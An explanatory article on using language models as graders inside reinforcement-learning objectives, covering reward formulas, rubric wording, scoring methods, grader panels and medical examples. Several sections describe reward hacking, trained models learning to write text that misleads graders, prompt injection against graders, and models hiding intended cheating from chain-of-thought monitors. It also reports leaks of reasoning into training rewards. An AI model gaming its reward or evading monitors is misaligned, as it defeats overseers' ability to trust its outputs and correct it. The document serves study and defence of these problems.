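# Using a Large Language Model as a Grader Inside an Objective Function

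## The parts of the loop: model, grader, definition and optimiser

A large language model can score an answer against a description of what a good answer contains. Software can then adjust another model until its answers score higher. Researchers and companies use this arrangement to train models on work that no simple program can check, such as medical advice or creative writing.

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. It writes an answer by making that prediction over and over. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives the model to respond to, such as a question, instructions, a document, or some mixture of these. An objective function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that "better" means a higher number.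 An optimiser is a procedure that repeatedly changes something to raise that number.

Reinforcement learning is one way to optimise. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains to developers that the model tries many possible answers, receives a numeric reward for each, and gradually shifts so that high-reward answers become more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. Here, a second language model produces the rewards.

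That second model is the grader, which papers also call a judge, a verifier or an autograder. It works from a grading definition, the written instructions for what to look for and how to score it. A rubric is a grading definition written as a list of checkable statements, called criteria, usually with weights. The trained model, which papers often call the policy, produces the answers that the grader scores, and its weights change as a result. The reward is the single number, computed from the grader's output, that the optimiser pushes up.

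### One turn of the loop

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the loop on about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers, which differed because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, then read each answer alongside a rubric specific to that prompt, and its score became the reward. An optimiser changed the trained model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more probable, and the slightly changed model answered the next prompts.

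OpenAI offered customers the same cycle as a service. The service sampled several answers per prompt, scored them, updated the model, and repeated this until the data ran out or the customer stopped the job. The company is phasing out its graders and the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows that depend on them, according to OpenAI's *Graders*.

The optimiser can also search without changing the model's weights, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or by trying different wordings of a prompt. In every version, the optimiser uses only the score and has no separate access to the medical facts or the patient.

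The outcome also depends on what the model already produces. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises developers to begin with a task that the model can already solve occasionally, because a model that never gets the answer right cannot improve. Training can reinforce faults in the same way. If one answer in sixteen contains a bad habit and receives a high reward, the habit will appear more often in the next round.

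### A question about ibuprofen

Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A good reply would warn that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, advise the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and name an alternative painkiller. The model writes two answers. Answer A gives the warning and the advice correctly but names no alternative. Answer B does all three but adds that a full daily dose is safe if the patient drinks plenty of water, which is false and could harm a patient who acted on it.

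| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of kidney harm | yes | yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | yes | yes |
| Names an alternative | no | yes |
| Makes a false claim about safety | no | yes |

Most people who had to give the patient one of these answers would choose A, which is incomplete but not dangerous. Suppose the rubric contains only the first three lines of the table, weighted equally, and the reward is the fraction an answer meets. A grader that judges every line correctly will give A two thirds and B full marks, so the optimiser will push the model towards answers like B.

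### What the loop maximises

In symbols, the loop tries to maximise the average of $J(x, y, D)$. Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the answer, $D$ is the grading definition, and $J$ is the grader together with whatever rule turns its judgments into one number. For training, with $\theta$ standing for the trained model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the model that has those weights, the full form is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ J(x, y, D) \right]$$

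The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the tasks in the training set and the current model's answers to them. If each prompt has its own rubric, $D$ changes with $x$.

The quality that people actually want appears nowhere in this expression. Call it $Q(x, y)$, on the same scale as the reward. The grader's score is a proxy for it, meaning a measurable stand-in. To see how the proxy can miss, imagine a perfect reader who applies the same definition without ever making a mistake, and write that reader's score as $J^*$. Then

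$$J(x,y,D) - Q(x,y) = \left[ J(x,y,D) - J^*(x,y,D) \right] + \left[ J^*(x,y,D) - Q(x,y) \right]$$

The first bracket is the grader's error. The second is the fault in the definition, which would remain even if the grader were flawless. Under the three-line rubric, Answer B has no grader error but a large definition error. Answer A can show the reverse. A lenient grader might count "ask your pharmacist what to take" as naming an alternative and give full marks when the correct score was two thirds. The criterion was clear enough, but the grader over-credited the answer, meaning it marked a criterion as met when it was not.

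So $J$ and $D$ can each be wrong while the other is right, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. A grader that overlooked the alternative in answer B would score A and B equally, and this mistake would make the ranking look less bad than before.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an experiment around this separation. They isolated the grader's errors by comparing the training grader's scores with those of three stronger models from different companies, using the same answers and rubrics. Such a panel is a reference grader, which checks progress but never supplies the reward. They isolated faults in the rubrics by asking strong graders to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. If the graders prefer the trained model's answers only when they have the rubric,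 a weak grader's misreading cannot explain the preference. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel's scores as more accurate than the training grader's but not as the truth, which is sensible because no instrument measures $Q$ directly.

A stronger grader shrinks the first bracket but not the second. The three-line rubric, for example, has no line about false claims, however capable the model that reads it. The boundary between the two brackets is less clear in practice than in the algebra. If a criterion is vague, people will disagree about what a perfect reader would say, so whether to attribute an error to the grader or to the rubric's wording is partly a matter of taste.

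Either bracket leaves room for reward hacking, which means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. With a fixed set of answers, a grader's mistakes don't change and can be counted. In the loop, the average runs over answers from a model that keeps changing towards whatever scores well, which includes good answers but also answers where $J$ or $D$ is too generous. A grader can therefore look accurate on the answers a model gives before training and be much less accurate on the answers it gives afterwards.

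### Tasks without a checkable answer

For some tasks, a short program can replace the language model as grader. It can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues show that it is a special case of grading by rubric, in which the rubric has one criterion with a weight of one and the grader returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such a grader seldom makes mistakes. The definition can still fall short, because a model may reach the right number by guessing or by bad reasoning, but there is little room for error.

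The ibuprofen question has no fixed answer for a program to match, because good replies can differ in wording, length, order and choice of alternative. A reply can also be good in one respect and bad in another, as answer B is. Mahmoud and colleagues say that an open-ended medical or scientific answer must be factually correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned all at once. It is nearly impossible to write a conventional program that checks all of this.

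People are the best graders for small numbers of answers, but 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each produce 320,000 answers in a single pass through the data. The optimiser also needs each batch of scores before it can take its next step.

The established compromise is a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would like. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback and covers any subject on which people can state a preference. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that the standard is implicit in thousands of individual choices, so a developer who wants to change it has to collect new ones. With a written definition, the developer can edit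 the text instead. That convenience is a large part of the appeal, but it doesn't ensure that the definition is right.

### From word overlap to rubrics

Automatic scoring of free text is older than large language models. BLEU, from 2002, and ROUGE, from 2004, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference answer written in advance. This method takes little compute, is repeatable, and works tolerably where good answers resemble one another. However, it captures little of a text's meaning. For example, "Ibuprofen is safe for you" and "Ibuprofen is not safe for you" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

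Written standards entered training in 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to make an assistant harmless using only around ten principles in plain language. Earlier work had typically needed tens of thousands of human judgments. They had a model write two answers to a harmful request, then asked a model which was better according to one of the principles. They trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments about helpfulness, and it supplied the reward. A model therefore applied the principles only beforehand, to build the data set, and did not use them to grade each new answer during training.

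Two papers made the case for using general-purpose models to grade open-ended text. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) put the criteria for a good news summary into a prompt and asked GPT-4 to score summaries by them. They compared its scores with human ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.51, while the three versions of ROUGE they tested averaged between 0.17 and 0.21. This was a large improvement, but it still left plenty of disagreement with the human ratings. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose between chatbots' answers. It agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

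Both papers were about measuring models, not training them, but Liu and colleagues warned that models might reinforce their own tendencies if anyone used a language model's scores as a reward. In their tests, GPT-4 gave summaries by a related model, GPT-3.5, higher scores than summaries by human writers, even when human judges preferred the human ones.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that the success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding in 2023 and 2024 drew attention to the tasks where those rewards could not be used. Meanwhile, grading definitions became longer and more specific. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. In July 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* put prompt-specific rubrics directly into the training loop, with a language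 model both writing the rubrics and grading by them. Chen and colleagues date the wider use of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026, when it spread from text to tasks that involve images and to models that act as agents.

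## How the grader turns an answer into a score

In a grading call, software assembles a prompt, the grader writes a reply, and software extracts a numerical score from that reply. Developers make choices at each step that can change the score even when the answer and the grading definition stay the same.

### Filling in the template

A prompt template is a fixed text with blanks that software fills in for each answer. For the ibuprofen question, the software would copy in the patient's question, the trained model's answer and the rubric. In OpenAI's templates, some blanks take material from the data set, such as a reference answer an expert wrote in advance, and the rest take the trained model's output.

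Mahmoud and colleagues published the prompt they gave both their training graders and their reference panel. The grader must write one entry per criterion, with an explanation followed by "true" or "false". Much of the prompt gives rules for cases that graders might otherwise treat differently. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, but if the criterion only lists examples after words like "such as", one example is enough. Some criteria describe faults, such as being too wordy, and for these "true" means that the answer has the fault.

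A reference answer makes grading easier, because the grader can compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge. In OpenAI's sample prompt, an exact match scores 1, a similar meaning scores 0.5 and anything else scores 0. Reference answers suit questions with one right answer. For the ibuprofen question, the grader could penalise a sound reply for recommending a different painkiller from the expert's.

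### From the reply to the reward

In the format that Mahmoud and colleagues use, software collects the true and false verdicts and combines them with the weights. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be its weight, which is negative for a fault. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer therefore earns points for having good features and for avoiding faults. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric gains a fourth criterion, "claims that a full daily dose is safe", with a weight of −2, while the other three keep a weight of 1. Answer A omits the alternative painkiller but doesn't make the false claim, so it gets 2 points for good features and 2 for avoiding the fault, which is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Answer B meets the three original criteria but makes the false claim, so it gets 3 out of 5, or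 0.6, and now ranks below the safer answer.

A grader that misread "true" as approval would reverse the scores, giving answer A 0.4 and answer B full marks, which is why so much of the prompt is about faults. The formula also gives a blank reply 0.4, because the reply makes no false claims. Neither problem arose in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, because all of their weights were positive.

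OpenAI's service prompts the grader for a single number and a list of reasoning steps. If the number falls outside the permitted range, software moves it to the nearest limit. If the reply contains no number, the answer scores 0.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* describes how Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, searches the grader's reply for a final line giving "C" for correct or "I" for incorrect. If Inspect finds neither, it leaves the answer unscored and excludes it from the average instead of asking the grader again.

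A default score of 0 penalises the answer for the grader's failure. If the grader produces a long response to a good answer without reaching a verdict, for example, the optimiser will push the model away from that answer during training. Leaving the answer unscored avoids this, but skews the average if failures are more common on certain answers, such as very long ones. A training loop must also either drop the unscored answer or call the grader again.

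Such failures can be frequent. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to grade by imitating a larger one. After the first stage of training, 5–10% of the graders' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping. A second stage, which penalised invalid scores, cut the share to less than 1%.

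### Pass or fail, or a number

A met/not-met verdict is easy to read and check, but it cannot distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. OpenAI advises developers to use scores that rise gradually as answers improve, so the optimiser can detect which changes help. A rubric with many criteria already does this to some extent, because its total can take many values even if each verdict is yes or no.

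If the grader gives a number, the developer must choose the scale. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of data set and grader. Each range was best for at least one combination. Developers should therefore test a scale on their own task rather than trust it because it worked well elsewhere.

A long scale does not guarantee fine distinctions either. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had graders score the two answers in each pair separately and counted how often the scores matched. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

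### The expected score

The same grader can produce finer scores. Before a language model writes a token, which is a word or piece of a word, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. When the next token is the score, these probabilities show how the grader's judgment is spread across the scale. Software normally keeps only the score the grader writes and discards the probabilities.

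The expected score uses all of them:

$$s = \sum_x x \, p(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible score and $p(x)$ is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted scores add up to 1. Suppose a grader using a scale from 1 to 5 assigns the following probabilities to the scores of two replies, with none on 1 or 2.

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
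| First reply | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second reply | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

For the first reply, the sum is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. The most likely score is 4 for both replies, so an optimiser that received only that score would treat them as equal, even though their expected scores differ by half a point. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason graders' scores conflict with their choices in direct comparisons.

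Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 settings, using pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of them. Much of the advantage came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal on the 9-point scale, its expected scores got 72% of the pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. These small differences are therefore useful, but they would often push an optimiser the wrong way.

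The same idea works for yes/no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the result is 0.75, and an answer could earn three quarters of the weight of a yes/no criterion. The method requires access to the grader's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold or limit to the 20 most likely tokens.

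### A direct verdict or reasoning first

A language model writes its reply from left to right, so the order of the fields matters. In the format that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the explanation comes before the verdict and can influence it. OpenAI's published format puts the score before the reasoning steps. A grader that fills in the fields in that order can only use the steps to justify a score it has already written, unless it reasoned before starting the reply.

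The evidence is mixed on whether a model grades better when it reasons first. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three small open models either to explain briefly before scoring or to score immediately. With expected scores, scoring immediately was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Once a model has written an explanation that leads to a 4, it puts nearly all of its probability on 4, so the spread that made the expected score useful shrinks. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

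Liu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite with graders they had trained to reason at length. The table shows how closely three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model they had learned from. A score of 100 is perfect agreement.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
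| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues asked models without special reasoning training for a brief explanation and compared their verdicts with human choices. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured agreement with a model that itself reasons at length, which favours graders that have learned to reason in the same way. Agreement on fixed answers turned out to be a poor guide to how such graders perform when they supply the reward.

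Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues used four machines with eight processors each to train the model, and another four to run the reasoning graders.

Decision models, at the other extreme, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of them with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons with them. This is a strong reason to try a decision model first when a training run needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

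### One call for the whole rubric or one for each criterion

A grader can judge the whole rubric in a single call, as in the prompt by Mahmoud and colleagues, or judge each criterion in a separate call. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. For example, the answer's clear warning about kidney harm might lead the grader to score it too highly on offering an alternative, which it doesn't do.

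Grading each criterion in a separate call appears to give much the same results in practice as grading them all in one. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each medical criterion in isolation, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models both ways and reached the same main conclusions. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, although Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises by a much smaller factor. A single call is a reasonable default unless a test on the task shows a halo effect.

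### Scoring one answer or comparing two

So far the grader has scored one answer at a time, which researchers call pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, it is given two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. This avoids having to decide what a 7 means. The order of the answers can affect its choice, so Wang and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

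Pairwise grading worked better for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. It agreed with human choices on 90.5% of one set of pairs when it picked a winner, and on 88.0% when it scored the answers separately. The smaller models often did better with separate scores, probably because considering two answers at once is harder. One of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on another set when it had to pick a winner without giving an explanation first.

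Liu, Yu and colleagues turned comparisons into a reward by having the model write several answers to each prompt and comparing them with one another. An answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. This reward is relative, so the best answer in a poor group can still earn the full reward.

The number of pairwise comparisons rises with the square of the number of answers. Eight answers need eight pointwise calls, but they form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the grader judges each pair in both orders. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise grader took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

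### One grader or a panel

Several graders can judge the same answer, and a rule then combines their verdicts. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of graders. If two of three graders mark "names an alternative" as met, majority voting gives the answer the credit. To count over-crediting by the training grader, Mahmoud and colleagues treated a credit as wrong only if all three members of their reference panel rejected it. They would not have counted the credit in this example as wrong, so their figures probably understate over-crediting.

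Inspect requires more than half of the full panel to agree. A grader whose reply is unreadable loses its vote, but the threshold stays the same. If one of three graders fails and the other two disagree, the answer remains unscored. If the user doesn't specify a grader, Inspect by default has the model under test grade its own answers, which is easy to overlook.

When several graders give numerical scores, software can average them or, as in *JudgeMoE*, combine the probabilities each grader assigns to the possible scores and then calculate an expected score. Liu, James and colleagues tested the second method with six small models in ten conditions and measured the rank correlation with human scores. With equal weights, the panel's correlation was 0.304, below the 0.341 of the best single grader in each condition. Adding a small model that learned how much weight to give each grader on each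 answer raised the panel's correlation to 0.383. Ten conditions were too few to establish that the weighted panel beat the best single grader, but its advantage remained when the researchers added six more.

A panel of graders can correct a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev, one of their decision models, was most confident and wrong. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A third or fourth grader therefore helps less than its extra cost suggests.

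### What the grader sees

For a question like the one about ibuprofen, the grader usually needs only the final answer. An agent that books flights or edits code also makes tool calls, which are requests to other programs, and its final message may describe actions the agent never took. OpenAI's templates therefore let the grader see the tool calls, and Inspect can show it the whole conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, half of the score depends on calling the right tool and half on giving it the right input. The example uses exact matching, which would reject "1" if the reference has "1.0". OpenAI suggests using a language model as a more tolerant grader.

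Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This is separate from any explanation the grader writes. A grader that reads the chain of thought can sometimes see that a correct answer was a lucky guess, or that a coding agent planned to cheat. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, GPT-4o monitored a more capable model for reward hacking in coding tasks. It detected reward hacking much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

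Giving the grader the same access would put the model's reasoning under optimisation pressure, because training changes anything that affects the reward in whatever direction scores higher. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, and the grader marks it down. The model could learn to stop faking results, or to fake them without writing that it will. Both changes raise the reward equally, but after the second, the reasoning no longer helps anyone trying to catch the cheating.

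Hiding the reasoning from the grader reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can affect the reasoning indirectly even when the reward does not depend on it. For example, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can change how the model reasons. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the threats to monitoring, along with accidental leaks of the reasoning into grading.

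Such leaks have happened at Anthropic. In a December 2025 revision to its report on Claude Opus 4.5, the company wrote that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025), but it did not fully follow that practice with later models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models.

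Anthropic later revised the figure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's August 2026 estimates: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three Opus models. The company acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed before it discovered others. According to Zvi, Anthropic thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning.

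Redwood Research proposes that developers test for such leaks by changing the reasoning in a sample of episodes, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes by more than its normal random variation. Redwood also estimates that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received would probably have exposed the 8% error. Both checks take little effort, so a developer who intends to keep the reasoning out of the reward has little reason to skip them.

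### The answer as untrusted text

The grader receives its instructions and the answer in one prompt, so it may not treat the answer only as material to grade. An answer could include a line that looks like a verdict, imitate the end of the answer section, or tell the grader to award full marks. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can arise in training without any intent, because an optimiser will reinforce any text that happens to raise the score.

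Inspect has several defences. It takes the last grade in the grader's reply, so an earlier verdict copied from the answer does not count. It also puts markers around the question, the answer and the criterion, each containing a random code generated for that grading call. The trained model writes its answer before the code is generated, so it cannot forge a marker with the right code. The prompt instructs the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. These measures add about 150 tokens to each prompt.

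The codes make forged markers easier to recognise, but persuasive text inside the genuine markers can still influence the grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues included rules and special markers against manipulation in their grading prompt from the start. Their trained models still learned to write text that misled the grader, and further changes to the prompt did not solve the problem.

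## What a grading definition contains

A grading definition can be as short as "Is this a good answer, from 1 to 10?" The grader must then decide what "good" means, how serious each fault is, and what separates a 6 from a 7. Given the two replies about ibuprofen, one grader might prefer answer B because it covers more, while another might prefer answer A because B contains a dangerous falsehood. Both would be following the instructions, and the developer could not tell from the scores how either grader had reached them.

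Gunjal and colleagues used a definition almost this bare as a baseline. They asked the grader to rate the overall quality of the answer from 1 to 10 and explained only that 1 was very poor and 10 was excellent.

A more specific definition for the ibuprofen question has four criteria, each worth a number of points.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of kidney harm | +5 | met | met |
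| Names a safer alternative | +3 | not met | met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | +2 | met | met |
| Makes a false safety claim | −5 | not met | met |
| Total | | 7 | 5 |

Software adds up each answer's points and divides by 10, the maximum, so A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5. Anyone who disagrees with that ranking can dispute a specific line or point value.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call the first kind of definition holistic, because the grader gives a single overall judgment. With an analytic definition, the grader scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic definition, like the table above, consists of statements that are each either true or false of an answer.

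### Wording the criteria

The short labels in the table still leave room for interpretation. Here is how a developer might spell out one of them.

| Part of the definition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quality being judged | How well the reply helps a patient with kidney disease to treat pain safely |
| Criterion | Names a safer alternative to ibuprofen (+3) |
| Counts | Paracetamol, also called acetaminophen, under either name or a brand name |
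| Does not count | "Ask your pharmacist what to take"; naproxen, which is a related drug and can also harm the kidneys |
| Ignore | Length, formatting, and anything the reply says about its own quality |

The line about naproxen is the most important. Without it, a grader with a weak grasp of pharmacology would probably accept any other painkiller, and the score would not steer an optimiser towards paracetamol. Gunjal and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader can apply it without specialist knowledge.

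"Makes a false safety claim" fails that test, because applying it requires knowing which claims are false. The developer can list likely falsehoods, such as the claim that drinking water makes a full dose safe, but no list will cover every false claim.

A criterion with a scale needs a description of each level. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact example. The researchers, at the investment company Vanguard, were training a small model to turn users' questions into search queries. Under their definition, the grader scores each of four criteria 0, 1 or 2.

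| Criterion | Weight | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user's intent | 0.35 | changes or loses it | some drift | keeps it fully |
| Includes the key names, dates and terms | 0.25 | drops or corrupts them | keeps some | keeps them all correctly |
| Is specific | 0.25 | vague, or stuffed with noise | somewhat specific | precise |
| Is well formed | 0.15 | malformed or chatty | minor issues | one clean line |

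The prompt also tells the grader to judge the rewritten text only as a search query and not to try to answer the question itself. The third criterion gives no credit for padding, so the trained model can't look specific just by adding keywords.

To write the definition, Bansal and colleagues sampled about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites. For each pair, an expert labelled how well the retrieved documents answered the question and explained why. These explanations became the four criteria. Before training, the researchers checked that the grader's scores followed the expert's labels. This was a weaker test than using new examples, because the labels came from the same sample that shaped the criteria.

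The definition seemed to improve the result. When the reward depended only on whether the search found the right documents, the trained model did no better than using the original question, with the answer appearing in the top three results 71.9% of the time in both cases. Adding the expert criteria raised this to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on their weight in the reward. The gain is small, but the grader was not involved in measuring it.

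Counts are often easier to apply than adjectives, but they can leave some answers without a matching level. Mahmoud and colleagues had their reference graders rate factual correctness from 1 to 7, where 1 meant five or more false claims, 3 meant three or four, 5 meant one or two minor errors, and 7 meant none. Answer B has one false claim, but it is not minor, so no level fits. They cover this gap with a separate safety scale, on which dangerous advice scores 1.

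Examples can also show where a boundary lies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company uses examples in the Model Spec, its long public description of how its models should behave. Most pair an acceptable response with an unacceptable one, often for a prompt near a boundary. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable response provides the plan, while the unacceptable one begins with ethical questions. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and concentrates on the most informative. For the ibuprofen rubric, a reply that recommends naproxen would be a more useful example than one that is obviously perfect.

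### How the points combine

The point values determine which faults a good feature can make up for. Answer B earns 3 more points than A for naming an alternative, so A ranks higher only if the penalty for B's false claim exceeds 3. With a penalty of 2, B would score 0.8 and A would still score 0.7.

Dividing by the positive points alone, as in the ibuprofen table, gives

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

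where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the grader's verdict, as before. A blank reply scores 0, because avoiding the false claim no longer earns credit. A reply containing nothing but the false claim scores −0.5. Some developers, including those behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), raise negative rewards to 0, which means the optimiser cannot distinguish that harmful reply from a blank one.

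Even with a penalty of 5, a reply that says only "ask your pharmacist first" scores 0.2, while answer B, which could injure someone, scores 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

One remedy is a gate, a condition that an answer must pass before its other points count. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer scores 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. If avoiding false safety claims were essential, answer B would score 0 and the cautious reply would score higher. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, applies a similar gate to the total. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets too few of them gets no credit.

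Gates suit dangers that no amount of helpfulness can offset, but they have two drawbacks. If every answer the model tries contains the same false claim, they all score 0, and the scores don't show which was otherwise best. One wrong verdict from the grader can also wipe out an answer's entire reward. A developer should therefore reserve gates for a few criteria that the grader can judge reliably.

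### Criteria that invite lenient marking

Suppose the first ibuprofen criterion read "warns of kidney harm and explains that kidney disease makes it more likely". A reply with only the warning should fail this criterion. A lenient grader finds the warning, describes it in its explanation, and awards all 5 points. The model being trained then earns no more points for adding the point about kidney disease.

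Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training graders gave too much credit. A language model described what had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into categories. The most common mistake, found in 32.9% of cases, was giving credit when only one of the two things a criterion required was present, even though the grading prompt required every part.

These figures are shares of all the mistakes, not error rates for each type of criterion. If many of the criteria were compound, the compound ones would account for many mistakes even if graders handled them as well as any others. The figures do show which types of criteria a developer could rewrite to remove many mistakes.

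Splitting a criterion that joins two requirements with "and" lets the grader judge each one separately, but it also lets an answer earn half the points for meeting only one. That may be fair when an answer gives a warning without an explanation, but it may not be when an answer names a drug without its dose, if the name alone is useless to the reader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a way to split the criterion without giving partial credit. The grader still judges each part separately, but software gives credit only if the answer meets every part in the group.

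Topic-level criteria are lenient for a different reason. An answer can meet them by saying something false about the topic. Answer B could meet the safety criterion "Discusses the risk to the kidneys" with its false claim that water makes a full dose safe. The criterion "States that ibuprofen can worsen kidney disease" is harder to meet by accident.

Precise wording helps only if the grader applies it. In 21.1% of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the grader checked whether the answer was broadly on topic instead of whether it made the required claim. In their sample of 500 prompts, criteria that merely asked for a topic carried only 3.3% of the weight, while those that asked for a specific assertion carried 49.4%, so graders were evidently treating many precise criteria as if they only asked for a topic. Adding a near miss that doesn't count, as with naproxen above, may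 help because it shows the grader an example that is on topic but doesn't meet the criterion.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is a large-scale example of these choices. Physicians worked on it over 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), and half of its 5,000 conversations have 11 or more criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, or following instructions.

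In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through several examples using a medical assistant that their company sells. In one, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommends fluids and discusses clotting treatment, but gives no specific dose and does not tell the clinician to call for emergency help.

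| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | met | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | met | +7 |
| Recommends clotting treatment and gives a specific dose | +8 | not met | 0 |

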